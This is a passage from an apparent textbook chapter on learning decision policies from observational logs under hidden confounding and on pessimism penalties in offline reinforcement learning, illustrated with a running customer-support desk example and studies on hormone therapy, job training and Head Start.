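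*A Bayesian machine learning approach to direct and spillover effects* (2026) deliberately uses a cautious prior. Its sensitivity parameter, κ, runs from 0 to 1, and larger values allow more bias. A uniform prior would put half the probability below 0.5 and keep the adjusted estimates close to the unadjusted ones, so the paper argues for giving large violations at least as much weight as small ones. That is a sensible way to test a conclusion, but the resulting probabilities depend on how severe the test was as well as on what anyone believes. A manager who uses them to calculate an expected value should know whether the prior was meant to express beliefs or to set a severe test.

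## Learning a policy that allows for hidden confounding

So far the manager has had to choose a single rule for all requests. A policy can instead use whatever the log records about each request. Suppose the desk's log shows which requests came from businesses.

| Customer | Requests | Passed to people | People resolved | System resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4,000 | 2,200 (55%) | 2,160 of 2,200 (98%) | 1,050 of 1,800 (58%) |
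| Other | 6,000 | 1,800 (30%) | 1,440 of 1,800 (80%) | 3,150 of 4,200 (75%) |

The totals are the same as before. With no hidden confounding, people would do better with both groups, by 40 points for businesses and 5 for other customers, so the best policy would send everything to people. Now suppose that Λ = 2, where Λ limits how far a hidden fact may change the odds of an action. Sharp bounds then put people's advantage between 28 and 56 points for businesses, but between −12.8 and 19.5 for other customers.

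All the earlier criteria assign business requests to people, but they differ on requests from other customers. Maximin assigns those to the system, which would resolve at least 67.5% of them, compared with at least 66% for people. Minimax regret assigns 60% of them to people. Max-min gain, which maximizes the guaranteed improvement over a baseline, assigns them as the baseline does.

A manager can work this out by hand for two groups. But with thirty recorded facts about each case, hardly any two cases are alike, so a computer has to search a limited class of policies, such as small decision trees or formulas that turn the facts into a probability.

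### Kallus and Zhou's method

Kallus and Zhou search for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over a baseline. The analyst first estimates how likely each action was, given the logged facts. Together with Λ, these probabilities give each case a range of possible weights, as in the previous section. For a candidate policy π and a baseline π₀, the analyst then finds the weights W within those ranges that make this gain as small as possible:

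Σₐ { Σᵢ Wᵢ [π(a | Xᵢ) − π₀(a | Xᵢ)] Yᵢ ÷ Σᵢ Wᵢ }.

Here Xᵢ stands for the logged facts of case i, π(a | Xᵢ) is the probability that the policy assigns action a to that case, and the sums over i cover the cases that received action a. The analyst then adjusts the policy slightly to improve this worst case, finds the worst weights for the new policy, and repeats both steps.

Finding the worst weights is quick because the computer only has to find a cut-off. It sorts the cases that received a given action by how much each adds to the gain, then gives the largest weight to every case below the cut-off and the smallest to every case above it.

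If the analyst knew the correct weights, comparing policies to the baseline would subtract the same amount from each policy's value and would not affect the choice. The worst-case weights, however, depend on where the policy and the baseline differ. When both treat a case the same way, its result adds nothing to the gain, however badly hidden confounders have distorted it. Uncertainty therefore lowers a policy's worst-case gain only where the policy departs from the baseline, which is why max-min gain keeps the baseline treatment for the desk's other customers.

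### The guarantee

Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's true gain is at least its estimated worst-case gain minus an error term that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of cases. If the search includes the baseline, the best worst-case gain is at least zero, because the baseline's gain over itself is zero. The learned policy is then no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error. If its estimated worst-case gain is well above zero, it also improves on the baseline with high probability.

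The theorem has four conditions. The true weights must lie within the assumed ranges, so Λ must be large enough. Results must be bounded by a known constant B. Every action must have had a probability of at least some ν > 0 in every kind of case, even when cases are also distinguished by hidden facts. And the class of policies must not be too flexible, or the search will fit noise.

For two actions and confidence 1 − δ, the error term is

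(BK + 3)/ν × √(2 log(20/δ)/n),

where K grows with the flexibility of the class. At the desk with Λ = 2, ν could be as low as 0.18, so at 95% confidence the term is at least 59 percentage points even if K is zero. The actual sampling error in 10,000 requests would be far smaller. The theorem is useful for showing that hidden confounding does not stop the error from shrinking, but the manager could not use its figure as a margin of safety. Estimating the action probabilities adds a further error, which grows with Λ.

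### The hormone therapy study

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on data from the Women's Health Initiative, whose observational study and randomised trial had opposite results for the effect of hormone therapy on heart disease. With both studies, an analyst can learn a policy from the confounded observational data and then check it against the trial, which is rarely possible.

The outcome in the test was systolic blood pressure, not heart disease. Kallus and Zhou made the data semi-synthetic by subtracting a bonus from each treated woman's blood pressure to represent other benefits, such as relief from menopausal symptoms. They tried 15 bonuses between 0 and 1.5 points. In the trial, therapy raised blood pressure by an average of 0.64 points (standard error 0.26). In the observational study, therapy appeared to lower blood pressure by 0.94 points (standard error 0.38).

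They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial, with treating nobody as the baseline. They used 19 values of Λ from 1.03 to 7.4. For comparison, they learned policies with two standard methods that assume no hidden confounding. One reweights the cases, and the other uses a causal forest, a machine-learning model of how an effect varies between people. The table gives some of the results for their own method, as the change in the outcome from the baseline. Negative numbers are improvements.

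| Bonus | Λ = 1.03 | Λ = 1.15 | Λ = 1.28 | Λ = 1.49 | Λ = 1.65 | Λ = 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.14 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| 1.50 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 0.67 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

With Λ close to 1, the learned policies did worse than the baseline of treating nobody. At Λ = 1.49 they did better than the baseline at 14 of the 15 bonuses, and from Λ = 1.65 upwards they were always within 0.08 points of it. At a bonus of 0.64, which cancels the therapy's average effect in the trial, both standard methods did harm. The cautious policies that achieved moderate improvements tended to treat younger women, which fits the clinical view that the risks outweigh the benefits for older women.

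The sign of the average effect clearly differs between the two studies, but the policy results are less certain. The largest improvement in the full set of results is 0.25 points, about the same as the standard error of the trial's average effect. The results at the largest bonus, 1.5, are also hard to believe. At that bonus, treating every woman in the trial should improve the outcome by about 0.86 points, yet the policies learned with Λ near 1 did about a point worse than treating nobody. That could happen only if the therapy's effects varied greatly and the policies picked almost exactly the wrong women.

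Kallus and Zhou's evaluation method may explain part of this. They reweighted the trial data without rescaling the weights because 50.2% of the women received therapy, which is close to half. But blood pressures are around 130, so if the weights assumed an exactly even split, treating everyone would look about 1 point worse than it is, an error larger than most of the effects in the table.

### Sharper bounds and better estimates

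Kallus and Zhou's bounds are sharp for the set of weights they allow, but that set includes weights that contradict the log. Suppose the desk's baseline sends everything to the system, and a candidate policy passes business requests to people. With Λ = 2, sharp bounds that exclude such weights guarantee a gain of 11 points over all requests, whereas Kallus and Zhou's formula gives a possible loss of 14 points. In the formula's worst case, businesses count as 24% of all requests when weighting people's results and 49% when weighting the system's, but they are 40% of requests in the log. No other policy has a guaranteed gain under the formula either, so the method would leave everything with the system.

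*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) removes this problem by using the sharp bounds in each kind of situation. These bounds have an explicit formula, so the computer doesn't have to search for the worst weights each time the policy changes. The formula depends on action probabilities and quantiles that the analyst must estimate, and errors in those estimates would bias the result. Hess and colleagues estimate that bias and subtract it, which gives the lowest possible variance in large samples.

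They compared methods on simulated data with two actions, averaging over ten runs and setting Λ to its true value. The table shows the average gain over choosing actions at random.

| True Λ | Standard method, no confounding assumed | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

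Caution worsened results slightly when confounding was mild and improved them greatly when it was strong. In another simulation, where the true Λ was 7, the new method still beat the standard one when the analyst set Λ to 100.

Hess and colleagues also used data from the International Stroke Trial, which compared aspirin, heparin, both and neither. They created hidden confounding by dropping 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then deleting the blood pressure column. Their method, at Λ = 24, produced the best of the policies compared. In a similar test on infant health data, it gained 2.4 to 3.1 points over random assignment, depending on Λ. The best standard method gained 2.2, and Kallus and Zhou's method gained almost nothing because it kept returning to its baseline.

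Better estimation only partly explains these differences. The new method uses maximin, while Kallus and Zhou's uses max-min gain, which favours the baseline by design. Hess and colleagues describe the two aims as equivalent, but they differ in the desk example. If the baseline sends other customers to people, max-min gain keeps them there and maximin moves them to the system. Hess and colleagues get the equivalence by bounding the policy and the baseline separately. People would resolve between 66% and 87% of other customers' requests, so separate bounds would imply that the baseline could do 21 percentage points worse than itself.

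### Choosing between the two aims

Jin, Xu and colleagues derive separate sharp formulas for maximin and max-min gain. Their method corrects for errors in the estimated probabilities and quantiles, so analysts can estimate these with flexible machine-learning models. In large samples, the estimation errors add nothing to the bound on the policy's shortfall, unlike in Kallus and Zhou's guarantee. Existing software for learning decision trees can then find the policy.

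In their simulation, with 2,000 cases and a true Λ of 4.5, a standard method treated 95% of people. The max-min gain policy performed best when the analyst assumed a Λ of about 2.7. The best value was below the true one because assuming the true Λ protects against the worst confounding of that strength, and the simulated confounding was not the worst possible. Max-min gain did better than maximin when the assumed Λ was below 4.5, but above that it treated too few people and did worse.

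The same problem appeared in the job training study, which covers 9,223 applicants. About 23% of them did not follow their random assignment, so hidden motives could affect who received training. With Λ = 1, the best simple rule assigned training to nearly everyone. With Λ = 2, the maximin rule assigned it to people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144. The max-min gain rule assigned training to almost nobody once Λ reached 1.5.

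Jin, Xu and colleagues present the rule at Λ = 2 as useful targeting, but their calibration against the instrument gave Λ = 4.5 for maximin and 2.5 for max-min gain. At Λ = 2.5, maximin already trained only about 4.6% of applicants. At the calibrated values, both criteria give policies that train hardly anyone, while a minimax-regret policy based on the instrument trained about 96%. The choice of criterion mattered far more here than any refinement in estimation.

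Their other application used data on 3,826 children to learn a policy for raising vocabulary scores. Of these children, 755 attended Head Start (a preschool programme for poor families), 2,020 attended another preschool and 1,051 attended none. With Λ = 1, the learned policy assigned nobody to Head Start. With Λ = 3.6, a value calibrated by leaving out logged facts, the maximin policy assigned a disadvantaged group to Head Start and most other children to no preschool. Jin, Xu and colleagues note that this fits the programme's mission. But maximin favours actions that are already common among similar cases, because their worst case is less severe. The policy may therefore partly reproduce past Head Start attendance, and no trial was available to check it.

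They also consider letting the current decision-makers keep choosing, an option whose value is known from the log. At the desk, the staff's present choices resolve 76.5% of other customers' requests, which is more than sending them all to people or all to the system can guarantee when Λ = 2. If the staff could keep choosing, maximin would send every business request to people and leave the rest to the staff's judgement. A baseline that passed on a random 30% of other customers' requests would not be equivalent, because it would not use what the staff know beyond what the log records.

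### When the data cover the wrong people

Partial identification can also arise without hidden confounding. A trial that assigns actions at random can still give misleading results if its participants differ from the people the policy will affect. Lei, Sahoo and Wager study this problem. They allow logged facts to have any effect on who takes part, but assume that hidden facts change the probability of taking part by at most a fixed factor.

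Suppose the desk ran a randomised trial with volunteer customers, in which people resolved 90% of requests and the system resolved 70%. If hidden facts could double or halve the chance of volunteering, failures could be between half and twice as common among all customers as in the trial. People would then resolve between 80% and 95% of requests and the system between 40% and 85%, so people's advantage would lie between −5 and 55 percentage points. The manager must choose among the same criteria as before, and Lei and colleagues derive the best policies under maximin, max-min gain and minimax regret.

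With the original log and Λ = 2, the advantage was between 8 and 35 points. The trial's range is wider because every result in the trial could be unrepresentative, whereas the log covers the whole population and shows part of each answer directly. But the two factors measure different things, so a factor of 2 may be much more plausible in one setting than in the other.

This also matters for the hormone therapy study. Kallus and Zhou note that the trial included few of the younger women who might benefit most. Using the trial to evaluate a policy that treats younger women therefore means relying on a small group, who may also differ from other women their age.

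### How much the guarantee protects

The guarantee can fail if the true confounding exceeds Λ. Suppose the desk's manager assumes Λ = 1.2, uses sharp bounds and takes the system as the baseline. The policy with the largest guaranteed gain then sends every request to people, with a guaranteed improvement of at least 15 points. If the true Λ is 2, the guaranteed improvement falls to 3 points. If it is 3, the policy's resolution rate could be 8 points below the baseline's.

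Kallus and Zhou recommend this kind of check. They learn a policy at each of several values of Λ, then plot its worst possible result at every other value. In the hormone study, leaving out logged facts mostly changed the odds of treatment by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, with exceptions such as age. They concluded that a policy learned at Λ = 1.14 should be safe for confounding up to 1.2. But by their trial estimates, the policy learned at 1.15 was worse than treating nobody at 12 of the 15 bonuses. If those estimates are right, the hidden confounding was stronger than they had inferred from the logged facts.

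Even with a correct Λ, the guarantee covers only the average outcome. At the desk, with a true Λ of 2, sending everything to people is better overall than the system, but businesses could gain while other customers lose almost 13 points. A manager who wants to protect every group has to check each group's bounds separately.

A policy guaranteed to be no worse than the baseline can still do harm if the baseline is harmful, even when that baseline is the standard of care. Kallus and Zhou used treating nobody as the baseline for hormone therapy, which the trial had already shown to be a sensible choice. An analyst whose baseline was doctors' earlier practice of prescribing it for prevention would have kept prescribing wherever the bounds contained zero, and could truthfully have called the policy no worse than current care.

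A method can also satisfy the guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline by returning the baseline everywhere. That may be the right answer when the data support no change, but it can also result from loose bounds, as it does with Kallus and Zhou's weights at the desk. Because the guarantee holds either way, an analyst should also report how often the policy departs from the baseline and how large a gain it guarantees. With sharp bounds and Λ = 2, the desk's policy changes the action for 40% of requests and guarantees a gain of 11 points.

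## Pessimism penalties in offline reinforcement learning

The methods in the previous section make one decision per case and base their caution on a range of possible results. Offline reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions, and most of its methods are cautious because they apply pessimism penalties to actions with little data.

### Values that depend on later decisions

A *state* is all the information the learner has when it chooses an action. The action brings a *reward* and leads, with some probability, to another state. Suppose the support desk can make a second attempt whenever the system fails on a request. The states are then "new" and "failed once", and a resolution in either earns a reward of 1. A discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes a later resolution worth less than an immediate one.

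The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the same total if the first action is a and the policy makes every later choice. To find the best policy, a learner can start with all values at zero and repeatedly apply the *Bellman update*:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

Here r(s, a) is the average reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

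As in the log, the system resolves 70% of new requests and people resolve 90%. Suppose that people would resolve 80% of the requests the system has failed on, that the system would resolve 20% of them, and, for now, that there is no hidden confounding. After the first update, a new request has a value of 0.70 if the system handles it and 0.90 if people do. The second update adds the value of another attempt, which raises the system's value to 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.916. The best policy therefore tries the system first and passes its failures to people, even though people do better on the first attempt.

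When the learner knows r and P, each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If there are too many states to list, the learner has to fit a function to the log instead. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) points out that the fitted values can then grow without limit, even with unlimited data and a class of functions that contains the correct one. The usual remedy is to assume that updating any function in the class gives another function in the class. Adding functions to the class can make that assumption less accurate.

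### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose the desk tries 20 reply scripts on 10 requests each, and every script has a true resolution rate of 50%. On average, the script with the best record will have resolved 79% of its ten requests. A manager who adopts it will be disappointed, even though each script's estimate was unbiased. Choosing the highest estimate favors estimates that are too high by chance, which statisticians call the *optimizer's curse*.

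Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a general formula. Let f(x) be the true value of option x, f̂(x) its estimate and x\* the best option. The regret from choosing the option with the highest estimate is at most

min over x of {[f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]} + max over x of {f̂(x) − f(x)}.

The first part is small if at least one good option has an estimate that is not far too low. The second is small only if no option has an estimate that is far too high. Underestimating a bad option does no harm, but overestimating it may lead the learner to choose it.

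Sequential decisions make overestimation worse in two ways. The Bellman update takes a maximum at every step, so an overestimate in a late state raises the values of all the states that lead to it. The number of possible policies also grows very quickly with the number of steps. Buckman and colleagues argue that in most real tasks good policies are rare and the data contain little information about most policies, so the policy with the highest estimate is probably both overestimated and bad. Unlimited data from a nearly perfect policy would not prevent this, because they would contain little information about the alternatives.

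### The lower-confidence-bound rule

The simplest remedy is to rank actions by the low end of a confidence interval. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this rule for a *bandit*, a problem with only one state and a noisy result for each action. The rule picks the action with the highest average result minus a penalty

b = √(2 log(4A/δ)/N),

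where A is the number of actions, N is the number of times the log contains this one, and δ is the accepted probability of error. For yes-or-no results, half of this penalty is enough.

Suppose the desk's log also contains five requests that staff answered with a help page, and all five were resolved. The help page has the highest average, 100%. With δ = 0.05, the halved penalty is 2.1 points for the system, 2.6 for people and 74 for the help page. The scores are then 68%, 87% and 26%, so the manager chooses people.

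The rule has a short guarantee. Let μ be an action's true average result and μ̂ its average in the log, and suppose every true average lies within b of its estimate. Write a\* for the best action and â for the chosen one. Then

μ(a\*) ≤ μ̂(a\*) + b(a\*) = [μ̂(a\*) − b(a\*)] + 2b(a\*) ≤ [μ̂(â) − b(â)] + 2b(a\*) ≤ μ(â) + 2b(a\*).

The first and last steps use the confidence intervals, and the middle step holds because â has the highest score. Regret is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best action, however uncertain the others are. If people are the desk's best option, the manager loses at most 5.2 points. If the manager instead chooses the action with the highest average, the bound is the uncertainty about the best action plus the largest uncertainty about any action, which gives 77 points.

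### Penalties over many steps

Jin, Yang and Wang extended the idea to sequences in 2020 with *pessimistic value iteration*, which subtracts a penalty at every Bellman update. Suppose the desk's log contains only 50 requests that people handled after the system had failed, of which they resolved 40. With four combinations of state and action now possible, the same formula gives sending a failed request to people a penalty of 24 points, which lowers its value from 0.80 to 0.56. Trying the system first is then worth 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.30 × 0.56 = 0.85 before its own penalty and 0.83 after it. The learner instead sends new requests straight to people, which is worth 0.87. If the log contained 1,000 requests that people handled after the system had failed, with the same success rate, the learner would try the system first.

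Jiang and Xie explain that the pessimistic policy falls short of any other policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties the other policy would incur. Penalties in states that the other policy never visits do not affect this bound.

*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced in the same year, doesn't calculate a confidence interval. It adds a term to the training loss that lowers the estimated values of actions the new policy favours and raises the values of actions in the log. If the learner stores a separate value for every state and action, minimising this loss subtracts

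α × [π(a | s)/π₀(a | s) − 1]

at each update, where π is the new policy, π₀ is the behaviour policy and the designer chooses α. The penalty measures how much more often the new policy takes an action than the log does. At the desk, it takes 1.5α from a policy that sends everything to people and 0.67α from one that sends everything to the system. The system wins once α exceeds 0.24, whether the log holds ten thousand requests or ten million, so the designer has to lower α as the log grows.

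In *version-space pessimism*, the learner keeps every value function that satisfies the Bellman equation on the logged data to within a tolerance, and scores a policy by the lowest value any of these functions gives it. This avoids separate penalties for each action. A similar method keeps every model of the environment that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. In theory, the tolerance depends on the sample size, the richness of the function class and the accepted probability of error. But finding the worst function is hard when the functions are neural networks, and Jiang and Xie note that practical versions of both this method and pessimistic value iteration use shortcuts that break the guarantees.

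| Method | What the penalty measures | What sets its size | Effect of a larger log of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound | Sampling error in an action's average result | Confidence level | Shrinks |
| Pessimistic value iteration | Sampling error in each update, added up over later steps | Confidence level and a scaling constant | Shrinks |
| Conservative Q-learning | Departure from the behaviour policy | Weight α | None unless the designer lowers α |
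| Version-space pessimism | Drop to the lowest value that fits the data | Tolerance for misfit | Shrinks |

### The case for pessimism

Without pessimism, the standard guarantees require the log to cover every policy that the learner might choose. *Single-policy coverage* is the weaker condition that the log covers one good policy. The usual measure of coverage is the largest ratio, across all combinations of state and action, of how often the policy would reach a combination to how often that combination occurs in the log. At the desk, this ratio is 2.5 for always choosing people, who handled 40% of requests, but about 2,000 for always choosing the help page. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, call coverage of one optimal policy arguably the weakest assumption that allows the best value to be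 learned accurately.

The difference can be large over many steps. If there are two actions at each of ten steps and every sequence of choices leads to a different state, there are 1,024 paths. No log can cover all of them with a coefficient below 1,024, but a log from a competent operator may cover the best path with a coefficient close to 1.

The learner doesn't need to know the coefficient either. Chen and colleagues describe a version of pessimistic value iteration that, ignoring logarithmic factors, needs about SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) logged steps to come within ε of the best policy, where S is the number of states and C is the coefficient for the best policy. They show that no method can do substantially better over all problems with the same C. If the log doesn't cover the best policy, the learner can still do nearly as well as the best policy the log covers.

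Pessimism also differs from imitating the log. If a log mixes a few cases from an expert with many random ones, a program that imitates it gets worse as the random cases accumulate. Buckman and colleagues point out that a learner with uncertainty-based penalties would still behave much like the expert. Organisations often have logs like this, where somebody did the job well some of the time.

### Does pessimism beat the alternatives?

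Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested the argument on bandits. They considered rules that add α/√N to each action's observed average, where N is the number of times the action appears in the log, and choose the action with the highest result. A negative α gives the lower-confidence-bound rule, a zero α picks the action with the highest average, and a positive α gives an *optimistic* rule, which favours actions with little data. When the counts are fixed and the true averages can take any values between 0 and 1, all three kinds of rule have the smallest possible maximum regret, up to a logarithmic factor.

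The least-used action explains this result. With five cases, the desk's help page could be much better or much worse than people. A manager may lose a great deal by being optimistic and adopting it or by being pessimistic and refusing it. No rule can remove that risk, because it is about 1/√N, where N is the number of cases for the least-used action.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. With two actions, a rule that leans slightly towards one makes very few mistakes when that action is better. Any single rule must do far worse on some problem than one of the two rules that lean this way, and the ratio of its regret to that rule's grows without limit as the log grows.

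In simulations with 100 actions, pessimism did best when the log contained many cases of the best or tenth-best action. Optimism did best when the log contained very few cases of the good actions and more of the bad ones, because there was enough data to rule out the bad ones. If chance decides which actions have plenty of data, the first situation is far more common. With ten actions, five of them well recorded, the pessimistic rule has a better regret bound than the optimistic one with a probability of at least 99.6%. This probability concerns the bounds rather than actual regret, although simulations gave a similar picture. It also assumes that chance decides which actions are well recorded, so it gives no assurance when staff have systematically overlooked the best option.

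To separate the rules, Xiao and colleagues divide the regret on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if one already knew which action was best. By this criterion, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, while the other two can be arbitrarily worse. This result describes precisely when pessimism works, but it is only a limited argument for using it, because the criterion gives more weight to regret where the log is informative about the best action, which is where the 2b guarantee is strong.

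The more recent result of Chen and colleagues is consistent with this. They limit the coverage coefficient of the best action, which excludes problems where that action hardly appears in the log. In the remaining problems, the pessimistic rule is reliable, while choosing the highest average can fail however large the log is. Pessimism is therefore the better choice for a manager who has reason to think the old policy often did the right thing. The manager cannot learn this from the log alone, because the log contains little data on the actions that staff avoided.

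Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, find a harder limit for sequences of decisions. Even with the best logging policy fixed in advance, the number of sequences needed can grow as A to the power H, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps, as long as there are more than H states. With two actions and 20 steps, that is a factor of about a million. They do not expect pessimism to help much in the worst case. They also observe that the promising test results almost always came from logs made by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which favour pessimistic methods, and they call such logs unrealistic. That seems too strong for a hospital or a support desk with trained staff, but their observation is a good reason not to expect the same results from a log of poor decisions.

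### How a penalty relates to a bound

The lower-confidence-bound rule is maximin over the set of states of the world in which every action's true average lies within b of its estimate. An action's lowest value in that set is its estimate minus its penalty b, so the action with the highest score has the best worst case. Version-space pessimism applies maximin to a set of value functions or models. Both sets reflect sampling error and shrink towards a single point as the log grows, provided it covers every action, whereas an identified set does not shrink with more data.

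The two approaches can give the same result for an action that nobody took, such as letting the system answer the legal complaints in the earlier example. When an action never occurs in a state, Chen and colleagues set its penalty to slightly more than the range of possible values, and its score becomes zero. Zero is also the no-assumption lower bound for a yes-or-no result. Scoring the legal complaints at zero gives the system an overall rate of 63%, the bottom of the interval found earlier.

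A learner that generalises between cases may give a very different penalty. Suppose a model predicts the system's success from the length of the message alone. The log contains many long messages that the system answered, so the penalty for legal complaints is small and falls towards zero as more such messages arrive. The penalty acts as a bound based on an unstated assumption that a legal complaint is no harder than any other message of the same length. An analyst who stated this assumption could also weaken it, for example by allowing the system's success on legal complaints to differ by up to 20 points from its 70% on other requests. The system's overall rate would then lie between 68% and 72%.

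Without any such assumption, the coverage coefficient for sending legal complaints to the system is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) notes that a learner then cannot reliably improve on the old policy. It recommends reporting an interval and not deploying the new policy when coverage is poor.

Hidden confounding causes more trouble because the log then contains plenty of misleading data on every action. In the earlier example of clear and muddled messages, people would have resolved 78% of all requests instead of the 90% in the log. The table shows the results of applying the lower-confidence-bound rule to increasingly large versions of the original log, without the help page.

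| Requests in the log | Penalty for people | People's penalised score | Sharp lower bound with Λ = 3 | Lower bound with no assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 87.5% | 78% | 36% |
| 1 million | 0.3 points | 89.7% | 78% | 36% |
| 100 million | 0.03 points | 90.0% | 78% | 36% |

The penalised score is meant to be cautious, but it starts almost 10 points too high and gets worse as the log grows, because the penalty shrinks toward zero while the error stays at 12 points. The guarantee also fails, because its first step assumes that each interval contains the true average. With 10,000 requests, the guarantee limits the loss from choosing people to about 5 points, but without a limit on hidden confounding, the loss could be as large as 46 points.

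A larger penalty based on counts would not solve this. The log has fewer cases for people than for the system, so people get the larger penalty. But with Λ = 3, the sharp lower bound is 12 points below the logged rate for people and 19 points below it for the system. The action with more data needs the larger correction because hidden differences between cases could have distorted its results more. To guard against both problems, a manager can start from the sensitivity bounds and widen them for sampling error.

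### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

In a single known environment, maximising a policy's return (its total discounted reward) also minimises its regret, because the best policy's return is a fixed number. Offline, the learner has a set of possible environments with different best returns, so the two objectives can lead to different choices. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with two actions whose confidence intervals overlap. Suppose the first action resolves between 40% and 60% of requests and the second between 30% and 70%. Maximising worst-case return selects the first action, because its worst case is 40% rather than 30%. The largest regret is 30 points for either action, since the first could lose 70 − 40 and the second 60 − 30. An even random split has a largest expected regret of only 15 points, so minimising worst-case regret selects the split.

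Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) use this difference in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* to answer Xiao and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues test rules that are pessimistic about return but judge them by regret, so it is not surprising that pessimism has no advantage in their bandit study. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider neither aim better, and think a designer has to choose between them before choosing a method. This reply removes the apparent contradiction, but it does not give a manager a reason to care about worst-case return, and the earlier objections to maximin still apply.

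### Pessimism relative to a reference policy

Bhardwaj and colleagues' own method, called ARMOR, uses a third aim. It keeps every model M of the environment that fits the log almost as well as the best-fitting one, then looks for the policy π that maximises

min over M of [J(π, M) − J(π_ref, M)],

where J is the average return and π_ref is a reference policy that the designer supplies. This is max-min gain for sequences of decisions. As with Kallus and Zhou's method, the reference's gain over itself is zero, so the learned policy is no worse than the reference if the set contains the true environment. This holds even if the reference takes actions that the log never shows.

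A small example shows how ARMOR differs from ordinary pessimism. A learner starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, but the log contains only moves to the left. Ordinary pessimistic methods go left because that end has the only reward in the log. Suppose the reference policy always goes right. In some models that fit the log, the right end has a high reward and a learner that went left would do much worse than the reference policy, so ARMOR goes right too.

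ARMOR found the better reward only because the reference policy was already heading there. If the right end had given no reward, the log would have been the same and ARMOR would still have gone right. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the method cannot improve on a reference policy that is optimal in at least one model in the set, which includes some very optimistic policies. They conclude that the reference defines the goal of learning and is more than a setting to tune.

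The guarantee also depends on how the designer builds the set. ARMOR's tolerance allows only for sampling error, so under hidden confounding the set built from a large log can exclude the true environment. The proof works for any set that contains the true environment, so a designer could replace ARMOR's set with all the environments that fit the log for a given Λ. The learned policy would again be no worse than the reference if Λ were large enough.

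### How much the size of the penalty matters

With the help page in the log, the manager would choose people if the confidence-based penalties were multiplied by anything from 0.14 to about 41, the help page if the multiplier were lower, and the system if it were higher. The multiplier hardly matters here because one option has both a high average and plenty of data. Conservative Q-learning is more sensitive to its penalty weight, α, on the same log, since its choice between people and the system changes at α = 0.24.

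For sequential decisions, Buckman and colleagues derive a regret bound for methods that penalise uncertainty with any weight α between 0 and 1. Raising α reduces the part of the bound that depends on the most uncertain policy and increases the part that depends on uncertainty about a good policy. The best weight generally lies between the extremes and depends on the log. They also show that penalties for departing from the behaviour policy may never lead to the best policy, even with infinite data. At a high enough weight, a method with such a penalty imitates the behaviour in the log.

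The most direct experimental evidence comes from Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), who ran ARMOR with a range of penalty weights on 14 logs from simulated walking robots and robot hands, using a reference policy that imitated an expert. On every log, the learned policy did about as well as the reference or better for a range of weights, and it was clearly better on five logs. Without the expert reference, the same method did worse than the expert on 12 of the 14 logs. These tests show that a good reference makes the choice of weight less critical, but they provide little evidence about sensitivity to the weight when no such reference exists.

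The same paper's comparison of published methods suggests that the form of the penalty can greatly affect performance. MOReL and MOPO both learn a model of the environment and act cautiously where the model is uncertain. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, MOReL scored 95 and MOPO 28 on one log from a hopping robot, but both scored 42 on a log from a running robot. The scores come from each method's original paper, and the methods differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

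Outside a simulator, designers cannot try several weights and keep the one that works best, so they have to estimate each resulting policy's value from the log. Jiang and Xie point out that the estimation methods have their own settings, which designers must also choose without a live test. Holding out part of the log for the comparison helps against sampling error but does not protect against hidden confounding, because the same staff made the decisions in both parts.

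## Hidden confounding in decisions with many steps

A pessimism penalty shrinks as the log grows, but the error from hidden confounding does not. Bounds can guard against that error in a single decision. Researchers have extended these bounds to sequences of decisions, but the bounds widen with every step. How fast they widen depends on whether the hidden facts change between steps.

### Why bounds widen

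Suppose a support case involves ten decisions, and at each one the staff's choice matches a new policy's choice 60% of the time, independently of the other steps. Then only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of logged cases match the new policy at every step, which is about 60 cases in a log of 10,000. If the manager assumes nothing about the staff, the other 99.4% could have ended either way under the new policy. The interval for the new policy's resolution rate is therefore 99.4 points wide, compared with 40 points for a single decision.

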